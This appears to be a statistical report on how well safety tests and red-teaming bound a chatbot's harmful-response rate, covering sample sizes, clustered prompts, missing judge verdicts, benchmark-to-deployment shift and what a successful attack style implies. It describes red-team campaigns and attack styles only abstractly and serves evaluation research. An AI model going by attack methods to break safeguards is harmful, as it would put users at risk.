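Suppose a regulator considers a bad release 100 times as costly as a delay and begins with even odds. Then $\tau$ is 0.01. Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean tests required:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

Kaur's results, again with the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, are:

| Standard for a clean run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
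|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Has under a 5% chance at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The entries depend on judgments about costs and prior odds. If the regulator had started with a 10% probability of the elevated rate instead of 50%, the number of clean tests needed at one in 1,000 would fall from 9,204 to about 4,800. The entries also depend on the acceptable rate. Testing against a rate of zero would roughly halve the entries in the last two rows, because a clean run separates the hypotheses better when one of them rules out harm.

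Kaur treats 100,000 independent tests as the most an evaluator can feasibly run, and concludes that no benchmark is sufficient for the rarest harms. The arithmetic is right, but the limit is a guess about budgets. OpenAI's deployment simulation already far exceeded it, using 1.3 million conversations and an automated grader. Importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and then corrects for this, can also reduce the number of samples needed.

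Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each version. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. NAAIMES, an international network whose members include Britain and the United States, published guidance on automated testing in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends checking in advance whether a benchmark has enough items and weighing the number of items and trials against cost. The guidance excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

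The likelihood ratio also applies to adaptive red-teaming if each campaign counts as one trial. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign would break an unacceptable model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall ninefold. About 4,400 prompts without a harmful output would lower the odds as much if an unacceptable model produced harmful outputs on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. If the same campaign would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. To estimate the 90% figure for a real campaign, the evaluator has to run it against a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a rate.

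### Clustered prompts and repeated responses

All these sample sizes count independent tests. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, or paraphrase the same request several ways, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If each group contains $m$ tests and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results in the same group, the variance of the estimated rate grows by the design effect:

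$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as precise an estimate of the rate as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

The effective sample size describes variance, and Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula. For example, with 52 groups of 10 prompts, a within-group correlation of 0.1 and a true harm rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs would be 0.5% if the prompts were independent. Using the effective sample size of 274 raises that to 6.4%. A beta-binomial model, which draws each group's harm rate from a Beta distribution, gives 2.6%. Both corrections make a test with no harmful outputs weaker evidence than the raw count implies, but using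 the effective sample size overcorrects in this example.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real evaluations of mathematics and coding. In one, a small mathematics model answered 100 school problems at a time. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals that assumed the problems were independent were equally wide in both cases, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10.

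The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so intervals must be 2.77 times as wide (the square root of 7.7). Intervals widened this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The correlation was 0.037 for coding tasks grouped by software repository, and grouping mattered much less. Neither correlation can be assumed to apply to harmful outputs, but together they show how much the correlation can vary between kinds of test.

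A test with few groups has too little data to estimate the correlation. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which estimate the extra variance from the groups in the test itself. Qiu tried a resampling version of this idea. With 10 templates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all 40 coding tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because there were no other repositories to compare. Qiu therefore proposes estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations. This also failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage reached only 76% with 10 templates. Safety evaluators use the same kind of statistic when they report whether any of several responses was harmful.

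Several responses to one prompt also form a group. Consider the two chatbots from the first section that had the same 2% failure rate on fraud requests. One always failed on the same 2 requests, so the correlation is 1, and collecting 100 responses to every request gives no more information about fraud requests in general than collecting one response to each. The correlation is 0 for the chatbot that failed equally often on every request, so all 10,000 of its responses count as independent tests. However many times the evaluator repeats them, $n$ prompts never give more information than $n/\rho$ independent tests.

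The same problem affects Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Kaur calculated the 0.33% to 3.09% interval above from the card's 4 flagged prompts out of 328, so it applies to the share of prompts, not of responses. The card gives no correlation between responses to the same prompt, but it reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples, which suggests that the responses were not independent. If the correlation were 0.5, the card's 1,640 responses would provide as much information as about 547 independent ones.

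Whether the choice of prompts adds uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, addresses this issue. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the larger population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, repeating each question enough times is sufficient, and the usual interval is too wide. For the larger population, the interval must also account for which questions the compilers happened to include. Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty can narrow this interval, but they require more assumptions. Neither interval applies to real use unless the questions resemble those users ask, and Kaur's comparison with ordinary chatbot queries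 gives reason to doubt that harmful-prompt benchmarks meet this condition.

### What a published margin covers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests 94.67% of the time (± 0.73%) without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time (± 0.08%) with the instructions used on claude.ai. The corresponding harmful-response rates are 5.33% and 0.47%. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages.

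The card does not define the margins or give the number of prompts alongside these results, which makes the margins hard to use. If they were ordinary 95% margins for independent responses, ± 0.73% would imply about 3,600 responses and ± 0.08% about 28,000. Claude Opus 5's margin of ± 0.16% without a system prompt would imply about 53,000. Anthropic pooled the Opus 5 results over runs with and without extended reasoning, which might explain part of the 15-fold difference between 3,600 and 53,000, but hardly all of it. Either the tests differed greatly in size or the margins include something besides independent sampling error.

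At best, such a margin covers chance variation in the prompts and responses sampled. It does not account for how often users send such requests, or for the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production but did not use in these tests. It also does not cover the grader's mistakes. Anthropic says that it grades conservatively, and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, lists grader errors as a source of uncertainty separate from the sampling of prompts and the variation between responses.

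The margins also work poorly near 100%. On harmful child-safety requests without a system prompt, the Fable 5.1 card gives a harmless rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past 100%. Opus 5 scored 100% on the same kind of test, and its card gives no margin. An exact interval would handle both cases. For example, if Opus 5 had answered 2,000 independent prompts without a failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its harmful-response rate for such prompts at 0.15%.

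## How do coherent bounds differ from confidence intervals, and can the two be combined?

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's real use and passes them to a judge. The judge labels 948 harmless and 2 harmful, and returns no verdict on the other 50, perhaps because they were too long to process or because the judge is a language model that refused to discuss them. Assume that every verdict it returned is correct.

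Many evaluators would drop the 50 conversations whose status is unknown. Two harmful conversations in the remaining 950 is a rate of 0.21%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 0.76%. An evaluator who keeps the 50 allows for anywhere from none to all of them being harmful, which means that between 2 and 52 of the 1,000 conversations are harmful, or 0.2% to 5.2%. Both calculations are correct, but their upper ends differ by a factor of almost seven.

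### What each interval promises

If 0.2% of conversations get a harmful verdict, 94.8% get a harmless one and 5% get none, the coherent bounds on the harm rate are 0.2% and 5.2%. Every rate in that range is consistent with at least one full probability distribution that matches these figures, and no rate outside it is. The bounds don't assign probabilities to the rates within them, so they don't make 2.7% any more likely than 5.2%.

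The evaluator had to treat the sample's shares as probabilities to get these bounds, which is a substantial step because coherence restricts only probabilities, not observed frequencies. Someone could see two harmful conversations in 1,000, give the next conversation a 30% chance of being harmful, and remain coherent, as long as they had assessed nothing that connects the next conversation to the first 1,000. Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, which is consistency among a person's own assessments, from external rationality, which is consistency with the evidence. Coherence requires only the internal kind. An observed frequency therefore enters the linear program only once someone adopts it as a probability, and the program does not check whether the sample was large enough to justify doing so.

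A confidence interval allows for small samples, but its 95% describes how often the procedure would produce intervals containing the true value over repeated samples. It does not follow that a particular computed interval has a 95% chance of containing that value. Jerzy Neyman, who devised the theory, asked whether one could say this and replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative", as Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) recall in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. The misreading is common even among experienced researchers, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

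A Bayesian interval does let people state the probability that the rate lies within it. It is also coherent, because it comes from a single full distribution. But it needs a prior for everything unknown, including the harm rate $\lambda$ among conversations with no verdict. The sample contains no information about $\lambda$, so if the prior treats $\lambda$ as independent of the other rates, the test leaves its distribution unchanged.

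Suppose two analysts have unlimited data in the proportions above. One starts with all values of $\lambda$ equally likely and ends up 95% sure that the harm rate is below 4.95%. The other starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, and ends up 95% sure that it is below 0.35%. These limits differ by a factor of 14, and more conversations would not reduce this gap. After 520 clean tests, the choice of prior could change the limit by a factor of three, but further testing would have reduced that difference.

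### Sampling error and missing knowledge

Econometricians call this an identification problem, which is one that would remain even if the sample were infinite. Sampling error comes from seeing only some of the cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026). Charles Manski has spent more than three decades studying partially identified quantities, meaning those that the data and assumptions confine to a range but not to a single value.

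His simplest case is missing outcomes, and it fits the missing verdicts exactly. Let $V$ be the event that the judge returns a verdict. The harm rate splits into two parts:

$$P(H)=P(H\mid V)\,P(V)+P(H\mid \text{not }V)\,P(\text{not }V)$$

A large enough random sample reveals every term except $P(H\mid \text{not }V)$, which is $\lambda$. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

$$P(H\mid V)\,P(V)\;\le\; P(H)\;\le\; P(H\mid V)\,P(V)+P(\text{not }V)$$

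The interval's width equals the share of conversations without a verdict. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives this interval as the exact set of possible values, so narrowing it requires more information. De Finetti's theorem gives the same interval when the inputs are the probabilities of the three kinds of verdict.

Dropping the 50 conversations amounts to assuming that $\lambda$ equals the rate among the judged ones. Statisticians call the assumption behind this "missing at random", meaning that whether a verdict is missing has nothing to do with whether the conversation is harmful. If it is false, a larger sample makes the confidence interval worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong rate. Even six harmful conversations among the 50 would bring the sample's total to eight, or 0.8%, which is above the 0.76% limit.

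Better data can narrow the bounds even when more data of the same kind would not, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also stresses. If human reviewers settle 40 of the 50 unresolved cases and find one harmful, the bounds become 0.3% and 1.3%. Grading another 9,000 conversations in the old way would leave the bounds about five percentage points apart.

The missing verdicts are a mild case of incomplete data, since the judge settled 95% of the conversations. If a judge's error rates are completely unknown, even a full set of labels may not restrict the harm rate at all. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that a valid 95% confidence interval must then run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

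### Adding sampling error at both ends

The figures of 0.2% and 5.2% are estimates from 1,000 conversations, so a complete answer has to widen the range between them to account for sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that the analyst must first choose whether the interval should contain the whole range between the true bounds in 95% of samples, or only the true harm rate. Covering only the rate is easier, since any interval that contains the whole range also contains the rate.

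Their interval for the rate is

$$\left[\;\hat\theta_L - C\,\frac{\hat\sigma_L}{\sqrt n},\;\; \hat\theta_U + C\,\frac{\hat\sigma_U}{\sqrt n}\;\right]$$

where $\hat\theta_L$ and $\hat\theta_U$ are the estimated bounds, and the two fractions are their standard errors. The multiplier $C$ solves

$$\Phi\!\left(C+\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_U-\hat\theta_L)}{\max(\hat\sigma_L,\hat\sigma_U)}\right)-\Phi(-C)=0.95$$

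with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. When the bounds are many standard errors apart, the true rate can be close to only one of them, so the interval can realistically miss it on only one side. The whole 5% chance of error can then go to that side, and $C$ is 1.645. When the bounds coincide, $C$ rises to the usual 1.96. Using 1.645 throughout would let coverage fall towards 90% as the bounds come together. It would also mean that an evaluator with a handful of missing verdicts could report a shorter interval than one with none.

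For the 1,000 conversations, the standard errors are 0.14 percentage points for the lower bound and 0.70 for the upper. The bounds are about seven times the larger standard error apart, so $C$ is 1.645. The calculated lower end is slightly below zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 6.4%. The normal approximation is poor with only two harmful conversations, but exact one-sided limits give a similar interval, 0.04% to 6.5%. Using $C=1.96$ to cover the whole range between the bounds would raise the upper end to 6.6%.

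Of the 6.4 points, 5 come from the missing verdicts and about 1.2 from sampling error. The next table keeps the same proportions and increases the sample:

| Conversations | Confidence interval after dropping the missing verdicts | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.76% | 0% to 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.18% to 0.24% | 0.18% to 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20% to 0.22% | 0.19% to 5.2% |

A cruder method works for any linear program. The evaluator sets confidence limits on each input so that all of them hold together in 95% of samples, then enters the limits into the program as inequalities. Whenever the limits hold, the true harm rate lies between the program's bounds, so the bounds have at least 95% confidence. This method tends to give wider intervals than necessary. In the example, limits of 0.72% on the share judged harmful and 6.54% on the share without a verdict add up to 7.3%,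 while counting both groups together, as 52 in 1,000, gave about 6.5%.

Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that Imbens and Manski's proof relies on an unstated condition that the sample must estimate the width of the range unusually precisely when that width is close to zero. Missing verdicts meet this condition. If the judge always returns a verdict, the estimated width is exactly zero in every sample. The condition can fail when the two bounds come from separate data, such as two months of traffic, and the estimated lower bound may then exceed the upper one. For such cases, Stoye's 2007 working paper offers an interval that is empty if the lower estimate exceeds the upper one by too much. An empty interval suggests that the inputs conflict, much as an infeasible linear program shows that they do.

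### The objection that the worst case is too pessimistic

For the harm rate to reach 5.2% in the sample, all 50 unjudged conversations would have to be harmful, about 475 times the rate among the judged ones. Few evaluators would believe that, but the bounds don't distinguish it from more plausible cases. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran, with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, proposed a conservative treatment of people who do not respond to surveys, but by 1977 Cochran considered the resulting errors too large to be useful, as Manski recounts. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise criticizes worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment because they often fail to show even whether the treatment helps or harms.

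Manski's reply is that the width is a true report of what the data establish. An analyst who wants a narrower range should start from the worst case, add assumptions one at a time, and state each of them. He calls the cost of doing so the law of decreasing credibility: stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less belief. For the missing verdicts, the steps might be:

| Assumption about the conversations without a verdict | Harm rate in the sample |
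|---|---|
| None | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| At most half are harmful | 0.2% to 2.7% |
| At most ten times as likely to be harmful as the judged ones | 0.2% to 0.31% |
| Exactly as likely to be harmful as the judged ones | 0.21% |

The third row is the most useful because it shows that even a tenfold difference between judged and unjudged conversations would barely matter. The evaluator therefore only needs to rule out a drastic difference, rather than defend the assumption that verdicts are "missing at random". This is easy if the verdicts are missing because a server failed at random, but hard if the judge is a model that refuses to discuss dangerous material, because the missing conversations may then be mostly harmful ones. Finding out why the verdicts are missing would improve the estimate more than any statistical refinement.

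Data can also test some assumptions. Verdicts alone cannot refute "missing at random", because it concerns only cases that nobody has seen. But suppose several clinicians treat similar patients, and an analyst assumes that the survival rate is the same for each group. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records give bounds of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. The common rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, does not affect the result. If the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption would have been false, sampling error aside. An evaluator can use the same method by assigning conversations to several review teams at random, which justifies assuming that the rate of harmful outputs is the same for each team.

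Cochran's objection is fair as far as usefulness goes, because a range of 0.2% to 5.2% cannot support a decision that depends on whether the rate is below 1%. But it does not justify reporting 0.03% to 0.76% instead without mentioning what happened to the 50 conversations. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, argues similarly against filling in missing values with random draws from a model, since the conclusions still depend on whether the assumptions behind the draws are credible.

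### When a confidence interval violates coherence

Morey and colleagues give an extreme example of a valid confidence procedure. To estimate an average, an analyst takes two measurements. If the first is larger, the interval is the whole number line, and otherwise it is empty. Before the data arrive, the interval has a 50% chance of containing the average, so this is a correct 50% confidence procedure. Suppose that, after seeing the interval, the analyst is still willing to buy or sell for 0.5 a ticket that pays 1 if the interval contains the average. When the interval is empty, an opponent sells the analyst the ticket and never has to pay. When it is the whole line, the opponent buys the ticket and collects 1, so the analyst loses 0.5 in either case.

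The same thing can happen with a harm rate when some bounds are already certain. The makers of the invented chatbot knew that its rate lay between about 0.01% and 1.01%. If they drew 100 random conversations and found 5 harmful, the exact 95% interval would run from 1.6% to 11.3%, entirely outside the known bounds. A count that high would occur in fewer than 0.4% of samples, so the method's 95% coverage guarantee would still hold. But anyone who then bet on that interval as if it had a 95% probability of containing the rate would be certain to lose. Keeping only the part of a confidence interval that lies within the known bounds preserves its coverage, but here nothing would be left. With 3 harmful conversations, the overlap would be 0.6% to 1.01%, a narrow range that looks precise only because the sample fits the bounds badly.

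In *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, Müller and Norets (2016) turn this into a general test. An inspector sees the data and the 95% interval and may object that the interval misses the true value. The inspector wins 1 if the objection is correct and loses 1/19 if it is mistaken, which are fair odds at 95%. The interval fails if some rule for when to object wins on average whatever the true value is. It passes if and only if it contains a 95% Bayesian interval for some prior. The exact binomial interval passes because it always contains the one from the Beta(½, ½) prior.

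A confidence interval can fail even if it is never empty. In an example that Müller and Norets take from the statistician David Cox, a measurement has a standard error of 1 or 5 with equal chance, and the analyst knows which. Suppose the interval is plus or minus 2.58 standard errors in the precise case and 1.70 in the imprecise case. It has 95% coverage overall and is shorter on average than the usual interval, which uses 1.96 in both cases. But in the imprecise case it contains the truth only 91% of the time, so an inspector who objects only in that case wins about 0.04 per objection on average. Müller and Norets also found that Stoye's interval fails, mostly because it is sometimes too short and only rarely because it is empty.

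Switching to a Bayesian interval removes the incoherence but can lose the coverage. The earlier analyst, who gave every value of $\lambda$ equal weight, became 95% sure that the harm rate was below 4.95%. If the missing conversations are all harmful, the rate is 5.2%, and this analyst will be confidently wrong in every large sample. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews a theorem that generalises this problem to any method that turns data into a single continuous probability distribution for an unknown parameter without real prior information. For any probability threshold below 1 and any frequency below 100%, there is a false claim to which the method will assign a probability above the threshold at least that often.

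Müller and Norets start with a Bayesian interval and enlarge it just enough to restore coverage. Martin replaces the single distribution with lower and upper probabilities. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) argues that reliable error rates for every possible claim require something of this kind. One way to obtain such probabilities is to compute confidence intervals at all levels, with each inside the next. The upper probability of a claim is then 100% minus the highest confidence level at which the interval excludes every value that would make the claim true.

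With one-sided upper limits for the 1,000 conversations, the claim that the harm rate is 7% or more has an upper probability of about 1%, so the claim that it is below 7% has a lower probability of about 99%. The claim that the rate is below 1% has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, because it depends on the 50 unjudged conversations.

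## What if the tests do not resemble real use?

The 1,000 conversations in the last example were a random sample of a chatbot's real use, so the verdicts on them could be used to estimate its harm rate directly. Most safety tests instead use inputs from a benchmark, a red team or the users of an earlier model. A confidence interval from such tests holds for inputs chosen the same way. To apply it to real use, an evaluator needs an assumption about how the test inputs relate to real ones, and that assumption often matters more than the number of tests.

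### A clean run with no link to real use

Write $r(x)$ for the query risk of input $x$, $D(x)$ for its share of real use and $T(x)$ for its share of the test distribution. The rate that the tests measure and the harm rate in deployment are

$$R_T=\sum_x T(x)\,r(x),\qquad R_D=\sum_x D(x)\,r(x)$$

Suppose the model responds harmfully to every input in some set $A$ and to no others, and the tests never draw from $A$. Then $R_T$ is 0 and no test produces a harmful output, but $R_D$ equals $D(A)$, the share of real use that falls in $A$, which can be as high as 1.

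Kaur points out that the proof still works if $A$ appears in the tests, as long as it is rare there. If $A$ makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts and 90% of real ones, 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding no harm, although the harm rate in real use is 90%.

A real chatbot is unlikely to behave like this. But evaluators believe this because of what they know about earlier models and their users, and the clean run adds nothing to that knowledge. In de Finetti's terms, the bounds on $R_D$ are vacuous until someone makes an assessment that connects $D$ with $T$.

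### Traffic that nobody tested

The simplest link divides real use into kinds of request and assumes that the tests represent some of those kinds properly. Let $u$ be the share of use that belongs to untested kinds, $r_t$ the harm rate in the tested part and $r_u$ the unknown rate in the untested part. Then

$$R_D=(1-u)\,r_t+u\,r_u$$

Setting $r_u$ to 0 and then to 1 gives

$$(1-u)\,r_t\;\le\;R_D\;\le\;(1-u)\,r_t+u$$

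The width of the interval is $u$, for the same reason that the share of missing verdicts set the width in the last example. If the tested kinds of request make up 98% of use and have a harm rate of 0.1%, they contribute 0.098 percentage points to the overall harm rate. The untested 2% contributes between 0 and 2 points, so the overall rate lies between 0.098% and 2.098%.

A modest assumption about the untested part shrinks it a great deal:

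| The untested part is at most | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 times as harmful as the tested part | 0.118% |
| 50 times as harmful | 0.198% |
| 100 times as harmful | 0.298% |
| No limit | 2.098% |

An evaluator who needs the rate to be below 0.2% therefore only has to argue that untested requests are at most about 50 times as likely as tested ones to produce harmful outputs. That may be easy to defend if the untested requests are in an unusual language, but it would be reckless to assume it for requests about weapons, where the ratio could well be in the hundreds.

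The evaluator can replace the assumption with tests. If the evaluator draws 300 requests at random from the untested 2% and none leads to harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate for those requests is about 1%, or ten times the tested rate. If the tested rate of 0.1% is treated as known, the upper bound on the overall rate falls to 0.118%. Another 300 tests of the kinds already covered would have left that bound at about 2.1%.

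The calculation also requires the correct share of real use for each kind of request. The makers of the invented chatbot knew the harm rate for each kind, but they might know the shares only roughly. If fraud requests make up 0.5% to 3% of use, medical questions 5% to 15%, and everyday questions the rest, the linear program gives a harm rate between about 16 and 76 per 100,000.

Strictly, a kind of request counts as tested only if the tests resemble random draws from real requests of that kind. A benchmark may include medical questions that doctors wrote in full sentences, while patients type fragments and leave out important facts. The evaluator would then learn little from the benchmark about how the AI responds to patients, even though both sets of questions are medical.

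### A limit on how far the mix can shift

Another way to link the distributions is to limit how much more common any input can be in use than in testing. Suppose $D(x)\le B\,T(x)$ for every input, where $B$ is some fixed number. Then

$$R_D=\sum_x D(x)\,r(x)\;\le\;B\sum_x T(x)\,r(x)=B\,R_T$$

If no input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in the tests, the harm rate in use is at most $B$ times the test rate. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because all the harm might come from inputs that are exactly $B$ times as common in use.

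The bound weakens quickly. The table multiplies the 95% upper limit from a clean run, which is about $3/n$, by different values of $B$:

| $B$ | 520 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests | 1,000,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 57% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | no limit | 30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | no limit | no limit | 3% |

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to $B$. Showing that the harm rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no harmful outputs when $B$ is 1, and about three million when $B$ is 1,000.

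For a fixed list of prompts, $B$ is infinite, because users type prompts that are not on the list. The assumption is reasonable only when it is applied to whole kinds of request and the tests are drawn at random within each kind. An evaluator can also set aside a share $\varepsilon$ of use to which the limit might not apply. The upper bound is then $B\,R_T+\varepsilon$. If $B$ is 3, the test rate is 0.1% and 2% of use is set aside, the bound is 2.3%, and most of it again comes from the share set aside.

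### When some kinds get too few tests

Nuclear engineers have also faced this problem. A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down in any of a list of possible incidents. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated incidents on the system at Sizewell B in England to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 incidents. The standard calculation requires the tests to include each kind of incident in the same proportion as in operation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a calculation without that requirement.

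Suppose kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of use and has passed $n_i$ independent tests without a failure. If its unknown failure rate is $q_i$, the whole clean run had probability $\prod_i(1-q_i)^{n_i}$. The 95% bound considers every combination of failure rates that gives the clean run a probability of at least 5%. Because $1-q$ is never more than $e^{-q}$, all those combinations satisfy

$$\sum_i n_i\,q_i\;\le\;\ln 20\approx 3$$

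What remains is a linear program, which maximises the overall failure rate $\sum_i p_i q_i$ under this constraint. The 3 works like a budget. A failure rate of $q_i$ for kind $i$ uses up $n_i q_i$ of it and adds $p_i q_i$ to the overall rate, so the worst case spends everything on the kind with the most use per test. The upper limit is therefore

$$3\times\max_i\frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

If the $N$ tests match real use, every $p_i/n_i$ is $1/N$ and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise, the limit is multiplied by $S$, the largest ratio of a kind's share of use to its share of the tests. This is the number $B$ from above, applied to kinds of request. The limit is then the same as it would be with $N/S$ tests that match real use.

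In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand. If the tests match real use, the limit is 0.1%. Only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%, cover one rare kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real use, and the most common kind's share is ten percentage points lower than in the tests, $S$ is 51 and the 3,000 tests count as only about 59, which raises the limit to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, so the formula is somewhat too cautious here, but an older formula they examined gives 0.2%, about 20 times too low.

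The remedy takes few extra tests. With 300 extra tests of the rare kind, a rise of ten percentage points in any one kind's share can raise the limit only to about 0.23%. With 300 extra tests of all five kinds, the limit stays at 0.1%. If the evaluator knows only that no kind exceeds 10% of use, about 300 clean tests of every kind are enough for a limit of 0.1%.

The formula doesn't work for a kind with no tests, but that kind's failure rate can't exceed 100%, so it adds at most its whole share of use to the limit. With 3,000 clean tests of the kinds that make up 98% of use and none of the other 2%, the limit is 2% plus 98% of 0.1%, or 2.098%. This matches the coherent upper bound found earlier, except that the 0.1% is now a confidence limit instead of a known rate.

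The method suits reactors better than chatbots. Engineers can list in advance the incidents a reactor might face, and a failure is obvious because the reactor doesn't shut down. Nobody has a complete list of what people ask a chatbot. Evaluators could add a final kind of request to cover everything else, but they would have to test it with requests sampled from real traffic, since nobody can write representative examples of requests that no one has thought of.

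### How far benchmarks are from real use

Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. On a measure that uses a neural network to compare meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks also differed from each other roughly as much as they differed from the real queries, so passing both is not good evidence that a model would pass in ordinary use.

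These numbers apply only to ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare with the benchmarks. No one can convert a similarity of 0.055 into a value of $B$. The figure is evidence that any link between these benchmarks and ordinary use must be justified, but it doesn't show how large an error to allow for.

A benchmark of deliberately hard cases usually has a far higher failure rate than production, as OpenAI's harassment prompts did, but it doesn't reliably show how the production rate changes. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's hard extremism prompts drew no unsafe responses from either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, while the production rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses. For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Across 13 cases in which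 the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts predicted the right direction in 7, little better than chance.

Replaying real conversations with the new model predicted the direction in 12 of the 13. Replay's main advantage for bounding is that developers can measure how far its rates are from those in real use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and on older ones from GPT-5.2's, and compared the results. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category. The largest total error was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator, and most of it came from differences between the replay and the live system. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay and live sampling pipelines, which they have since fixed.

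A developer could use the factor of 2.5 as a linking assumption for the next release, so that a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would allow for 25. This factor has more evidence behind it than most values of $B$ an evaluator might choose, but the evidence comes from one release, and a new tool could attract requests that no earlier user made. Replays also have a detection limit, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one case in 200,000 messages.

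Outsiders cannot access private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. WildChat contains little of that work, so the larger errors again seem to come from untested traffic.

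### What a successful attack implies about the rate

A red team's success proves that harm is possible, but it gives a useful lower bound on the harm rate only if someone knows how often such inputs occur in use. If inputs of some type $A$ make up a share $D(A)$ of use and lead to harm with probability $r_A$, then

$$R_D\;\ge\;D(A)\,r_A$$

Suppose a red team finds a style of request that draws a harmful response 30% of the time. If 1 in 10,000 real requests has that style, the harm rate is at least 3 per 100,000. If no real user writes that way, the style adds nothing to the rate. Until we know how often the style occurs in real use, the lower bound from this evidence is zero.

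The developer can often find the frequency by searching past conversations for the same style. That frequency may change, because more people will try an attack once it becomes public, and attackers will switch to something else if the developer blocks it. The 30% may also change with the test. Kaur stresses that an observed rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule and how responses are sampled, as well as on the model.

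This makes a limit on $B$ especially hard to justify for attackers, who look for inputs that testers missed. A limit on their share of traffic is easier to justify. If attackers send at most 1 in 1,000 requests, they can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the harm rate, even if every attack succeeds. That may be reassuring enough for insults or bad medical advice. It offers little reassurance if one success could be a disaster, because that success could still occur when the average rate is tiny.

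### Forecasting the worst query

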